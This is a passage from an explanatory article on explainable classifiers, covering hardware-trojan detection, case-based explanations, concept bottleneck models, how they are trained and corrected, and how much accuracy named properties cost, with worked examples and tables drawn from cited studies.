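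### A harder test with five measurements

Handwriting suits the property-based approach because people have many words for shapes, but hardware trojans are a harder test. Whitten and colleagues (2026) compared the vote of the 31 property classifiers with a single boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the ones before it. Both used the same five measurements of each gate.

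The paper's main table compares the untuned property classifiers, at 1.7% precision, with the boosted trees, at 48.1%, but the researchers had already tuned the trees' alarm threshold on separate data. The table below compares models at the same stage of tuning. The tuned property classifiers use the Matthews weights and the stricter threshold. Some of the accuracies are calculated from the published counts.

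| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 property classifiers, untuned | 1.7% | 88.9% | 0.034 | 67.7% |
| Boosted trees, untuned | 11.9% | about 82% | 0.207 | about 96% |
| 31 property classifiers, tuned | 78.1% | 34.7% | 0.481 | 99.5% |
| Boosted trees, tuned | 48.1% | 69.4% | 0.568 | 99.3% |
| Always "harmless" | undefined | 0% | 0 | 99.4% |

Accuracy is useless for this comparison because there are so few trojans. The tuned boosted trees find 50 of the 72 trojans in the test set but are slightly less accurate than the rule that finds none. Whitten and colleagues report that the tuned trees are 31.6 points more accurate than the untuned property classifiers. When both are tuned, the property classifiers are 0.2 points more accurate than the trees, although they miss about two thirds of the trojans.

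The boosted trees have a higher F1 score than the property classifiers, 0.568 to 0.481. The property classifiers have higher precision, but the boosted trees can match it with a stricter threshold. The tuned property classifiers find 25 trojans with 7 false alarms, while the boosted trees find 40 at a threshold that allows at most 11 false alarms. The researchers appear to have chosen that threshold from the test results, which slightly favors the trees, but the difference is large.

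The main weakness of the property-based system here was its supply of properties. A transform can extract something new from the pixels of a digit, such as a loop or an endpoint, but each gate came with only five numbers. Of the 31 combinations that served as properties, five are single measurements and the other 26 regroup the same numbers. One of those 26 contains all five, so the classifier that uses it has the same inputs as the opaque model.

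The new weights also changed which combinations mattered. With the product of four measures that worked well for handwriting, the top five classifiers used one or two measurements each. With the Matthews correlation coefficient, the top five were five different classifiers that used three or four each. The average explainability of the top five fell from 0.85 to 0.45 by the 2024 formula, so the tuned system relies more on combinations that are hard to put into words.

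Whitten and colleagues suggest building properties that correspond to ideas engineers already have. For example, dividing a gate's input count by its distance from an output would express "complex logic near an output" as one number. They also suggest comparing a gate with others in its own circuit, because the five measurements depend strongly on circuit size. This dependence also limits the results in the table, where training and test gates came from the same 30 circuits. When the researchers held out a whole family of circuits, the F1 of the boosted trees fell to 0.033.

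### Similar past cases as a reason

An opaque classifier's decisions can also be explained with examples instead of properties. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) developed this approach for medicine. They used the trained model itself to measure which training cases were most similar to a new case. For a neural network, this can mean finding training cases that produce similar activations.

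Whitten and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the opaque classifier makes the decision and a separate search finds the training gates whose five measurements are closest to those of the new gate. A neighbour at distance d has weight 1/(d + 1)². The "correspondence" is the share of the neighbours' total weight that comes from those in the predicted class.

Like any post hoc explanation, explaining a model by similar cases does not reduce the model's accuracy. On MNIST, an SVM explained this way keeps its 97.9% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for SVMs in ten property flows.

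Correspondence averaged 96.5% across all gates in the 2026 study, but only 75.3% for trojan gates. Like accuracy, the overall average obscures weaker results on trojan gates because almost every gate is harmless and surrounded by harmless neighbours.

Two gates from the 2024 trojan study show the uses and limits of similar cases. The study also multiplied the weight of each trojan neighbour by about 263 because such neighbours were rare.

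The first gate was a trojan that both the property-based system and the opaque classifier missed. The search found 57 harmless gates with the same five measurements. Any classifier that uses only these measurements has to treat the trojan and those 57 gates alike, so this error was almost unavoidable. The correspondence was only 57.8%, because a single nearby trojan carried almost as much weight as 196 harmless neighbours. An engineer who saw that figure would have had reason to inspect the gate, whereas the property-based system had called it harmless with 74.3% confidence.

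The opaque classifier correctly labelled the second gate harmless, but the property-based system got it wrong. The gate's three nearest neighbours were also harmless, but ten trojans lay slightly further away, and the multiplier made them outweigh the harmless ones. The neighbours therefore indicated a trojan with 99.6% correspondence, contradicting the classifier. Whitten and colleagues describe such conflicts as rare, but the neighbours do not depend on which classifier made the decision. Caruana and colleagues' method is closer to faithful in this respect, because the model determines which cases count as similar.

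Showing similar cases also doesn't name the property. A clerk who sees five earlier 4s next to the new digit can check that they look alike, but she has to find the open top herself.

The 2026 study also applied LIME and SHAP to the same boosted trees. For each gate, both methods ranked the five measurements by importance. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.30, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For example, the correlation is 0.30 if one method orders the measurements A, B, C, D, E and the other orders them B, D, C, A, E, which puts the first method's top measurement fourth. The methods compute different quantities, so neither is necessarily wrong, but an engineer who asks for the main reason behind an alarm may get a different answer from each.

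## How can a neural network be made to decide through named properties?

The flows in the handwriting system vote for characters but do not report which properties they found. A concept bottleneck model, which is a neural network, avoids this problem by first scoring every named property, for example "closed loop: 0.02", and then choosing the class from those scores alone. The network learns to detect the properties from examples, so nobody has to program a transform for each one. But it needs a list of properties and some way to learn what each name means.

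### Attributes before deep learning

Computer vision researchers used this two-step approach before deep networks became dominant, and called the properties attributes. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Its 65 small classifiers each scored a photograph for one feature, such as eyeglasses, a moustache or a round jaw, and a final classifier compared the two photographs' lists of scores. On a standard test, the system made about 24% fewer errors than the best earlier one. On new images, the attribute classifier for smiling was right 95% of the time, while the one for wavy hair was right only 64% of the time.

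Many cues to a person's identity can't be described in a few words. Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers to recognise when part of a face resembles that of one of 60 reference people, such as a nose like Owen Wilson's. These classifiers alone reduced errors by 26%, and combining them with the named-attribute classifiers reduced errors by 32%, so the resemblances provided useful information that the named attributes did not.

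*Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes to recognise animals that did not appear in the training photographs. It used an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal. A system can learn to detect stripes from photographs of tigers and hooves from photographs of horses. If the table describes zebras as striped and hoofed, the system can then recognise a zebra without having trained on one. An ordinary classifier can't do this, because it needs examples of every class.

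Networks that go directly from pixels to the class soon overtook these systems in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) combined the two approaches by showing how to convert almost any neural network into one that decides through properties. Interest then grew quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on such models, two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images.

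### An encoder and a predictor

To make the conversion, a developer resizes one layer of the network so that it has exactly one unit for each property, and trains each unit to match its property. Everything up to that layer is the encoder, g. It turns an image x into a list of property scores, ĉ = g(x). Everything after it is the predictor, f, which turns the scores into a class:

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

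The predictor never receives the image, so whatever it uses has to pass through the property scores. This is the bottleneck. In most models the predictor is linear, which means that it gives each class k a weighted sum of the scores:

S(k) = b(k) + Σⱼ w(k, j) ĉⱼ

The weight w(k, j) measures how strongly property j counts for or against class k, and b(k) is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest total.

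Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 properties, such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The bird model had a linear predictor. The X-ray model used a small three-layer network, so a reader could see which signs it had found but could not read off how much each one counted towards the grade.

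The encoder is still an opaque deep network, like the classifiers inside the handwriting system's flows. If it scores "striped chest" at 0.9, we can't see how it arrived at that number. But here the developer trains the encoder on the property itself and can measure how often it is right. On the birds, its property scores were wrong about 3% of the time.

A developer could also train an ordinary network and then search its activations for the properties, as TCAV does. Koh and colleagues tried this with a linear classifier for each property, and the error rate in predicting the properties was 9%, about three times the bottleneck model's. A person can change one property in a bottleneck model by overwriting its score, but even an accurate linear classifier would not show how to change one property inside an ordinary network without changing the others.

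### One prediction worked by hand

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a correction with a model that misses a bird's striped chest. The example below uses two species and three properties from that study, but the scores and weights are invented and the constants are set to zero.

| Property | Score | Weight for Savannah sparrow | Weight for Le Conte's sparrow | Adds to Savannah | Adds to Le Conte's |
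|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | +3 | −2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.6 | −2 | +2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| White throat | 0.9 | +1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Le Conte's sparrow wins by 1.0. The usual formula for converting totals into probabilities gives it e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.0), or 73%.

To find a contrastive reason, we subtract one column of weights from the other. The lead of Savannah over Le Conte's is

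5 × (striped chest) − 4 × (warm eyebrow) + 1 × (white throat) = 0.5 − 2.4 + 0.9 = −1.0

The eyebrow is the main evidence for Le Conte's. The low score for stripes is also necessary, because a high one would have reversed the result. A template could therefore produce this sentence: "This is a Le Conte's sparrow and not a Savannah sparrow because it has a warm-coloured eyebrow and its chest is not striped."

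The sentence gives the value of each property and explains why the runner-up lost, which the handwriting system's sentences did not. It is also faithful to the predictor's arithmetic. But suppose that a birdwatcher looks at the photograph and sees stripes on the chest. The reason is false about the bird, and because it is checkable, she has found the model's mistake. She changes the score for "striped chest" from 0.1 to 1, and the predictor runs again:

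Savannah: 3.0 − 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.7

Le Conte's: −2.0 + 1.2 + 0 = −0.8

The model now predicts Savannah sparrow with a probability of 97%. Such a correction is called an intervention. Because it changes only the model's score, it shows how the class depends on that score but not what in the input led the encoder to output 0.1.

The sentence leaves out the exact value of each score. With the other scores fixed, the answer switches to Savannah, the striped species, as soon as the score for stripes passes 0.3. At 0.4, the template would still describe the chest as "not striped", although that score had changed the answer to Savannah. Differences like this allow leakage, in which the scores carry class information beyond what the property names express.

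Knab and colleagues point out that most models give a property a score near zero in three different situations: the property is definitely absent, the evidence for it is weak, or the model can't determine whether it is present. If the bird in the photograph has its back to the camera, a low score for stripes on its chest doesn't justify the claim "its chest is not striped". They consider this problem largely unexplored, even though a contrastive reason often depends on a property being absent.

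### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example consists of an image x, its true property values c and its class y. Let L_Y measure the error in the predicted class and Lⱼ the error in the predicted value of property j. Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures.

| Training | Encoder g | Predictor f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Minimise Σ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) | Minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y), using the true properties |
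| Sequential | The same, and then keep g fixed | Minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), using the encoder's scores |
| Joint | Minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)] over both parts at once | The same sum |

In independent training, the predictor learns from correct labels, such as a 1 for "striped chest". In use, it receives uncertain scores, such as 0.6, that were absent from its training. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training the predictor on the encoder's scores. If the encoder often misses stripes, the predictor can learn to rely less on that property.

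Joint training also lets the class error change the property scores, and the number λ controls how much. With λ at zero, the properties have no influence and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The bird value applies to each of 112 properties, so together the properties counted about as much as the species.

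Joint training gave the most accurate bird classifier of the three, but independent training responded best to corrections. A person who corrects a score enters a true value, and only the independent predictor was trained on true values. The predictors in the sequential and joint bird models also took raw scores with no fixed upper limit, so there was no obvious number to enter for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

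Correcting a model's property scores can even make its predictions worse. In a joint X-ray model trained with λ = 0.01, which puts little weight on the model's ten properties, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The units were still named after the properties, but the predictor was using their values for something else.

The survey finds no dominant training procedure in current work. Joint and sequential training are both common. Independent training is generally better for corrections and for limiting leakage, but it needs property labels for both parts of the model, and many datasets have none.

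### How much a correction changes

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by copying true values from the dataset. On the X-rays, where severity is graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They had ranked the signs beforehand by how much each correction helped on separate data.

The bird model needed several corrections before its accuracy improved much. The simulation picked properties at random, so many corrections were irrelevant to the bird. It also corrected related properties together, because a person who reports that a wing is black has also ruled out every other wing colour on the list.

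These results are probably too favourable. They assume that the person correcting the model never makes a mistake. The true values for the birds also describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so each correction gives the model part of the standard description of the correct species.

In the sparrow example, the correction left the eyebrow score at 0.6, although a bird with a striped chest is less likely to have a warm-coloured eyebrow. Some newer methods use such correlations to update the other scores when a person corrects one. Others suggest which scores to check first, or store a correction and apply it to similar images later. Knab and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested any of this with real users.

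### Properties that people label

The original method is to have people choose the properties and label every training image with them. This can be cheap for features that anyone can see. Kumar and colleagues collected more than 125,000 labels for faces in a month for less than $5,000, keeping only labels that three online workers agreed on.

Labels for birds are harder to get right. The dataset that Koh and colleagues used has 11,788 photographs and 312 properties, or about 3.7 million labels. Each label came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert. For the same species, some workers labelled the belly red and others reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow photograph. They then kept only the 112 properties that applied to at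 least ten species.

This removed much of the noise, but it changed what the labels mean. Males and females of a species can look different, as can young and adult birds, and some photographs don't show the chest at all. The training data give them all the same values, which rewards the encoder for identifying the species and outputting its usual properties. The animal data have the same limitation. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* describes 30,475 photographs with 85 attribute values for each kind of animal, not for each photograph.

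Radiologists labeled each knee in the X-rays individually, which is expensive. Koh and colleagues also had to drop eight of the 18 available signs, including cysts, because too few knees showed them for the model to learn from. The model's explanations therefore can't include cysts, even for a patient who has one.

### Properties that a language model lists

A developer without property labels can ask a language model what each class looks like. The usual tool for detecting the properties it describes is CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers of the same length. Training on captioned images makes an image's numbers similar to those of a text that fits it. The similarity between a photograph and the words "striped chest" can then serve as the photograph's score for that property.

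Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a complete system this way:

1. Ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete phrases that are too long, too similar to a class name, too similar to each other or a poor match for all the training images.
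3. Train one unit per phrase so that its scores across the training images follow the same pattern as CLIP's similarities.
4. Delete any phrase whose unit fails to match that pattern well enough.
5. Train a linear predictor with most of its weights at zero.

Removing class names in step 2 matters because a property called "sparrow" would explain nothing. For step 3, let q be a unit's scores and p CLIP's similarities, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The match is

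sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

where the cube applies to each image's value separately. An image two standard deviations above the mean counts as 8 and an image one standard deviation above it counts as 1, so the images that show the property most clearly dominate.

The process takes between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, it produced 4,505 properties. Each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights, which can be printed as a list but are too many to describe in one sentence.

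LaBo, a system from 2023, also begins with properties from a language model and scores them with CLIP. According to *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026), LaBo chooses its final list by submodular selection, which favours properties that add something to those already chosen.

The names take almost no effort to produce, but no person has checked them against the images. Step 4 only tests whether a unit's output matches CLIP's scores. If CLIP gives any small brown bird a high score for "striped chest", the unit will too, whether or not the bird has stripes. Knab and colleagues add that this approach needs no labels but does need a model already trained on the subject, which may not exist for unusual medical images. The predictor can also give weight to irrelevant properties. Wang and Paschke describe how such a model may classify cats by vehicle properties such as "body paint" or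 "doors".

### Random words in place of descriptions

Menon and Vondrick use a language model's descriptions without training anything. Their method completes a phrase such as "a waffle, which has a round shape" with each description d in the class's list D(k), and averages the similarities to the image:

S(k) = (1/|D(k)|) Σ similarity(image, d)

The classifier picks the class with the highest average similarity, and the descriptions with the highest similarities look like the reasons for its choice. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the content of the descriptions matters by replacing them with random words and strings of characters, producing phrases like "a waffle, which has foot loud". The table gives the average accuracy on eight image datasets with one version of CLIP.

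| Text that CLIP compares with the image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34% |
| Class name with GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56% |
| Class name with one random set of those descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| Class name with random words and characters | 58.57% |

The random words helped as much as the real descriptions. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, because many variations on a phrase give a steadier estimate of how CLIP represents the class name. Using the best-matching description instead of the average lowered accuracy, which is hard to explain if the descriptions supplied real evidence. Some descriptions were also poor, such as "webbed feet", which GPT-3 listed for Peking duck even though the Peking duck in that dataset is a dish.

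With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions still scored 0.2 and 0.6 points higher. Adding them to the random words and a general category such as "food" also raised the average from 59.47% to 60.21%. So the descriptions have some effect, although Roth and colleagues think part of it is only a different kind of noise.

This is strong evidence against reading those descriptions as reasons. "It is a waffle because it has a round shape" may be true of the picture, but the improvement in accuracy doesn't show that the shape influenced the answer. The finding doesn't carry over directly to Label-free CBM, because every phrase in the experiment contained the class name, which accounted for most of the accuracy. A bottleneck model scores "round shape" without the class name. It can still do well with meaningless properties if the list is long enough, but for a different reason, related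 to leakage.

### Features that a network finds before anyone names them

A developer can also let a network find recurring patterns first and name them afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations for each image as a combination of a few features from a large pool. Using so few features per image often makes them easier to interpret than the original activations.

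Such a pool may contain thousands of features, far more than one task needs. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, choose a small set by comparing the bottleneck model with an opaque classifier, the teacher. At each round, they find the images on which the current features reproduce the teacher's output worst, and the parts of those images that the teacher uses but the current features miss. Features that are active there become candidates. Let R be the part of the teacher's output that the current features can't yet account for, and cⱼ the strength of candidate j on every training image. The method adds the candidate with the highest

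sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀ R‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

This favours a feature that is strong on the images with the largest unexplained remainder. The final predictor trains on a random number of features from the start of the list, so it can also work with an incomplete list. For an easy image, it can stop once it is confident enough, which shortens the explanation.

No one has to label properties or write a list, but someone has to name the features. The quick method uses CLIP to find the word most similar to the images in which a feature is active. If a feature is active on ripe tomatoes, fire engines and stop signs, both "red" and "shiny" fit, and only a further test can distinguish between them. A more careful method edits images, for example by turning the fire engine green, and checks whether the feature is still active. This takes too much work for thousands of features but is practical for a few dozen.

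Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the results. A name can be correct while the model relies on the feature for a bad reason. For example, a classifier might recognise wolves by a feature accurately named "snow", and a reviewer who knows about wolves would spot the problem. Features without a good name are harder to deal with, since removing them may lower accuracy and keeping them leaves a gap in the explanation.

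### Letting other information past the properties

A list of properties is complete if it contains everything about the image that matters for the class. In symbols, y ⊥ x | c, which means that once you know the properties c, the image x tells you nothing more about the class y. The list for the X-ray task comes close, because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. The list for the bird task is less complete. If two species agree on every listed property and differ only in tail shape, a predictor that uses only those properties can't separate them until someone adds tail shape to the list.

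Designers who can't complete the list often add a side channel of unnamed numbers, r(x), like those in the networks that Debot and Marra studied. With a linear predictor, each total becomes

S(k) = b(k) + Σⱼ w(k, j) ĉⱼ + Σᵢ v(k, i) rᵢ(x)

This extra term has the same purpose as the opaque eleventh flow in the handwriting system. In some models it is called a residual, because it fits what the properties don't capture. Oikarinen and colleagues describe an earlier design, the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, in which the term is optional. Without it, the model was often much less accurate than an ordinary network.

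The side channel makes corrections less reliable, as Koh and colleagues warned, because it may carry its own version of a named property. Suppose the sparrow model had a side channel that also missed the stripes and added 4.0 to Le Conte's lead. The birdwatcher's correction moves the named part from 1.0 in favour of Le Conte's to 3.5 in favour of Savannah. It doesn't change the side channel, so the total still favours Le Conte's by 0.5 and the answer stays the same.

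Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, pass the extra information through the properties themselves. For each property, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the property is present. The predictor receives a mixture:

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

If p is 0.1 for the striped chest, the mixture is nine tenths v⁻, the vector for "absent". If a person corrects p to 1, the mixture becomes v⁺. The design keeps a named value that people can correct, and it represents absence with v⁻ rather than just a zero. But v⁺ and v⁻ depend on the image. Two images that both score 0.9 for stripes can give the predictor different numbers and be classified as different species, and "it has a striped chest" would not explain the difference.

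A side channel can also help ensure that each property score reflects only the property it names. If the list of properties is incomplete and there is no side channel, training pushes the missing information into the named scores, where nobody can see it. Knab and colleagues describe recent work that adds an explicit side channel to control where this information goes.

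## How much accuracy do named properties cost, and must they?

A concept bottleneck model without a side channel can lose accuracy in two ways. Its list of named properties may lack one needed for the decision, or its encoder may misjudge a property on the list. Designers add a side channel to recover the lost accuracy.

### When the list leaves something out

Suppose a model has to separate two equally common species of sparrow. In 80% of photographs, the listed properties settle the species. In the other 20%, they take the same values for both species, so any rule that uses only the list has to guess between two equally likely answers. The best possible accuracy is

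80% + ½ × 20% = 90%

and no amount of training can raise it. For any list of properties c, the limit is

A(c) = E[ max_y P(y | c) ]

A predictor reaches this limit if it picks, for each combination of property values, the most common class among images with that combination.

The limit depends on more than the number of properties. Eight yes-or-no properties have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own. But birds of the same species differ, some species look alike, and a photograph may hide the one feature that distinguishes two similar species.

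Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how accurate a classifier can be using only the named properties in CUB, the set of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. They trained classifiers on the property values that online workers had recorded for each photograph, so no network had to detect the properties. The best classifier identified the species in 37.5% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Labelling mistakes account for part of the shortfall, and a network may also detect degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label can't record. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a plausible range rather than a strict limit. Widely used bottleneck models score above 70% on these birds, which raises the question of what other information their property scores contain.

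### When the encoder misjudges a property

Detection errors compound. If an encoder detects each of three properties correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

of cases. A model that needs all three to recognise a species will therefore fail on about one bird in seven. If any two of the three are enough, the figure rises to

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 99%

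so overlapping evidence can make up for imperfect detection. Koh and colleagues' bird model depended on such overlap. Its 112 property scores were each wrong about 3% of the time, and with independent errors all 112 would be right for only 3% of birds. A weighted sum can absorb a few mistakes.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, since a blurred photograph can spoil several properties at once. Correlated errors make it more likely that all the scores are right together, but they also make overlapping evidence less useful, because the scores that could compensate for a wrong one tend to be wrong at the same time.

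Errors can accumulate when a model decides in stages. Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree, with a separate short list of properties at each branch. A model might first separate animals from vehicles, then domesticated animals from wild ones. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. When the total number of properties was fixed, deeper trees were less accurate because each branch had fewer properties and errors accumulated along the path. The tree alone barely reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an opaque classifier scored 94.75%, a tree without properties scored 94.67%, and a tree with properties scored 92.26%.

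### Why a bottleneck cannot raise the best possible accuracy

Let g be any procedure that turns an image x into property scores. Then

A(g(x)) ≤ A(x)

The proof takes one step. Any rule f that works on the scores is also a rule for the image, f(g(x)), so the best rule for the image must be at least as accurate as the best rule for the scores. This is the accuracy counterpart of the data processing inequality. The two best rules are equally accurate if the list of properties is complete, so a bottleneck doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

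The inequality compares the best possible rules, and trained networks fall short of those. Suppose the best possible rule would be 99% accurate using the photographs and 95% accurate using a list of properties, but an opaque network trained on the photographs reaches only 92%. A model that uses the properties could reach 93% and beat the opaque network. When training data is limited, a good list of properties may even improve accuracy, because it directs the model to features that matter.

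### The gap with properties that people chose

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared six kinds of bottleneck model with an opaque one on up to three sets of photographs. The opaque model was the same kind of network, trained only to predict the class. They also tested a new training method, which maximises

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

where X is the image, Z the network's internal numbers, C the property scores and Y the class. The first two terms reward property scores that preserve useful information and predict the class. The last term penalises scores for carrying more information about the image, and β sets the size of the penalty.

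The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly. In the basic model, the encoder and predictor train together, and the predictor receives plain property scores. IntCEM gives the predictor a list of numbers for each property, as concept embedding models do. AR-CBM predicts the properties one after another, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | Objects (aPY) |
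|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 91.9 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| Basic bottleneck | 70.8 | 87.6 | 79.7 |
| Basic bottleneck with the penalty | 72.7 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 | 88.4 | 87.3 |
| Best model with the penalty | 77.8 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| Smallest accuracy gap | 14.1 | 0.7 | −1.3 |

Even the best bottleneck model made nearly three times as many errors as the opaque model on the birds. The gap almost disappeared on the animals, and several bottleneck models slightly beat the opaque model on the objects. In the bird task, a model must tell apart 200 species, many of them similar, using a list of properties that leaves out much of what distinguishes them. Common animals differ in more obvious ways, such as stripes and hooves.

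Accuracy also depends on the training method. On the objects, the penalty raised the basic model's accuracy by 6.3 points with the same list of properties, so most of the original gap there came from how the model had learned to use the list. On the birds, the penalty raised the same model's accuracy by only 1.9 points.

### The gap with properties from a language model

Many newer systems start from a backbone, a large network already trained to turn images into lists of numbers. For a fair comparison, researchers also train an opaque classifier on the same numbers, usually a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each class.

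Wang and Paschke made this comparison on six image datasets with a version of CLIP that outputs 512 numbers per image. Their tree model used properties that a language model had listed.

| Images | Classes | Properties | Linear probe | Tree model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60 | 94.59% | 91.59% | 3.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 77.53% | 72.29% | 5.24 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 101 | 202 | 95.00% | 84.60% | 10.40 |
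| CUB (birds) | 200 | 400 | 71.68% | 65.68% | 6.00 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 400 | 75.25% | 70.79% | 4.46 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 73.03% | 72.88% | 0.15 |

The gap for birds is 6 points here, against 14 in the previous comparison, because the opaque classifier is about 20 points less accurate than Galliamov and colleagues' opaque network and had less accuracy to lose. The smaller gap isn't a sign of better properties, since the tree model, at 65.7%, is also less accurate than their basic bottleneck.

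The tiny gap on ImageNet is weak evidence that the named properties are sufficient. Two ordinary bottleneck models without a tree came just as close to the linear probe. They had 1,000 property scores for a backbone that outputs only 512 numbers, and that many scores can preserve almost all the information in the backbone's output, whatever the scores are named.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found larger gaps with a design meant to stop the model from bypassing its properties. On 100 ImageNet classes, the linear probe reached 91.30% and their basic model 82.27%. On Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place, they reached 47.33% and 33.64%. The researchers then used distillation, which trains the predictor to match the linear probe's probabilities as well as the correct labels. The probabilities can show, for example, that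 a photograph labeled as a husky also looks somewhat like a wolf. Distillation raised accuracy to 85.47% and 35.44%, still 5.8 and 11.9 points below the linear probe.

Tapli and colleagues also varied the backbone and the vision-language model that supplies the property scores for training. With a ResNet backbone on the 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy ranged from 85.56% to 90.12% depending on the vision-language model. With a stronger backbone, Perception Encoder, the linear probe reached 96.56% and the best property-based model 96.14%, a gap of 0.4 points. That property-based model was nearly 5 points more accurate than the opaque classifier on ResNet. A developer who compares a new opaque network with an old property-based one will therefore attribute to the properties a difference that comes mostly from the backbone.

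Their best model scored 81.56% on all of ImageNet, compared with reported scores of 83.97% for LaBo and 71.95% for Label-free CBM, both earlier systems. These figures rank property-based systems but don't show how much accuracy those systems lose relative to an opaque classifier, because the comparison doesn't include one and the systems use different backbones.

### Properties chosen to match an opaque classifier

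ANYBOTTLE has the smallest consistent gaps. It starts with thousands of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder and keeps those that best reproduce an opaque teacher's output. The teacher and the bottleneck model use the same fixed backbone. Stammer and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages recall across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A negative gap means that the bottleneck model scored higher than its teacher.

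| Images | Classes | Features kept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (easy ImageNet classes) | 10 | 34 | −0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | 1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | −0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | 0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | −1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | 2.2 |
| Average | | 145 | 0.4 |

These results are partly due to the selection method. When the researchers picked features at random, the models needed 231 features on average and the gap grew to 2.1 points. On skin lesions, it grew from 2.2 to 11.7 points. On text, the method came within 0.2 points of the teacher at sorting news articles by topic and at identifying the role of sentences in medical abstracts, using about 100 features per task.

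Most decisions need only some of the listed features. On three of the image sets, the model reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 features or fewer. It needed two features to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a photograph of a polar bear.

The skin lesion task, the only medical one, had the largest gap and the longest list, even though it has only seven classes. The model needed 135 features to reach 90% of its own full accuracy. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to a difficult task with very uneven classes and a weak teacher. The original features also fit medical images poorly because they came from a general collection of pictures. Adjusting them to the task narrowed the gap considerably. A dermatologist checking this model would have to review hundreds of features.

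The largest task has 102 classes, so these results don't show what would happen on all of ImageNet. The teacher is a small network on a fixed backbone, and training the whole network for the task might produce a more accurate opaque model and a larger gap. Beating a weak teacher also proves little, since in one text experiment the bottleneck model beat its teacher by 16 points but was still right only 44% of the time.

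The teacher's faults carry over too. The method selects features for reproducing the teacher's output, so if the teacher recognises a disease from a ruler in the photograph, the bottleneck model probably will as well. A short list of features should at least make this reliance on the ruler easier to spot. The accuracy figures also describe features that had no names when the model was built. An automated system proposes names afterwards, and Stammer and colleagues leave open whether those names are right. The gap of 0.4 points is therefore the accuracy lost by deciding through a short list of features, and requiring properties that a person can name and check may lower accuracy further.

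### The dispute over the trade-off

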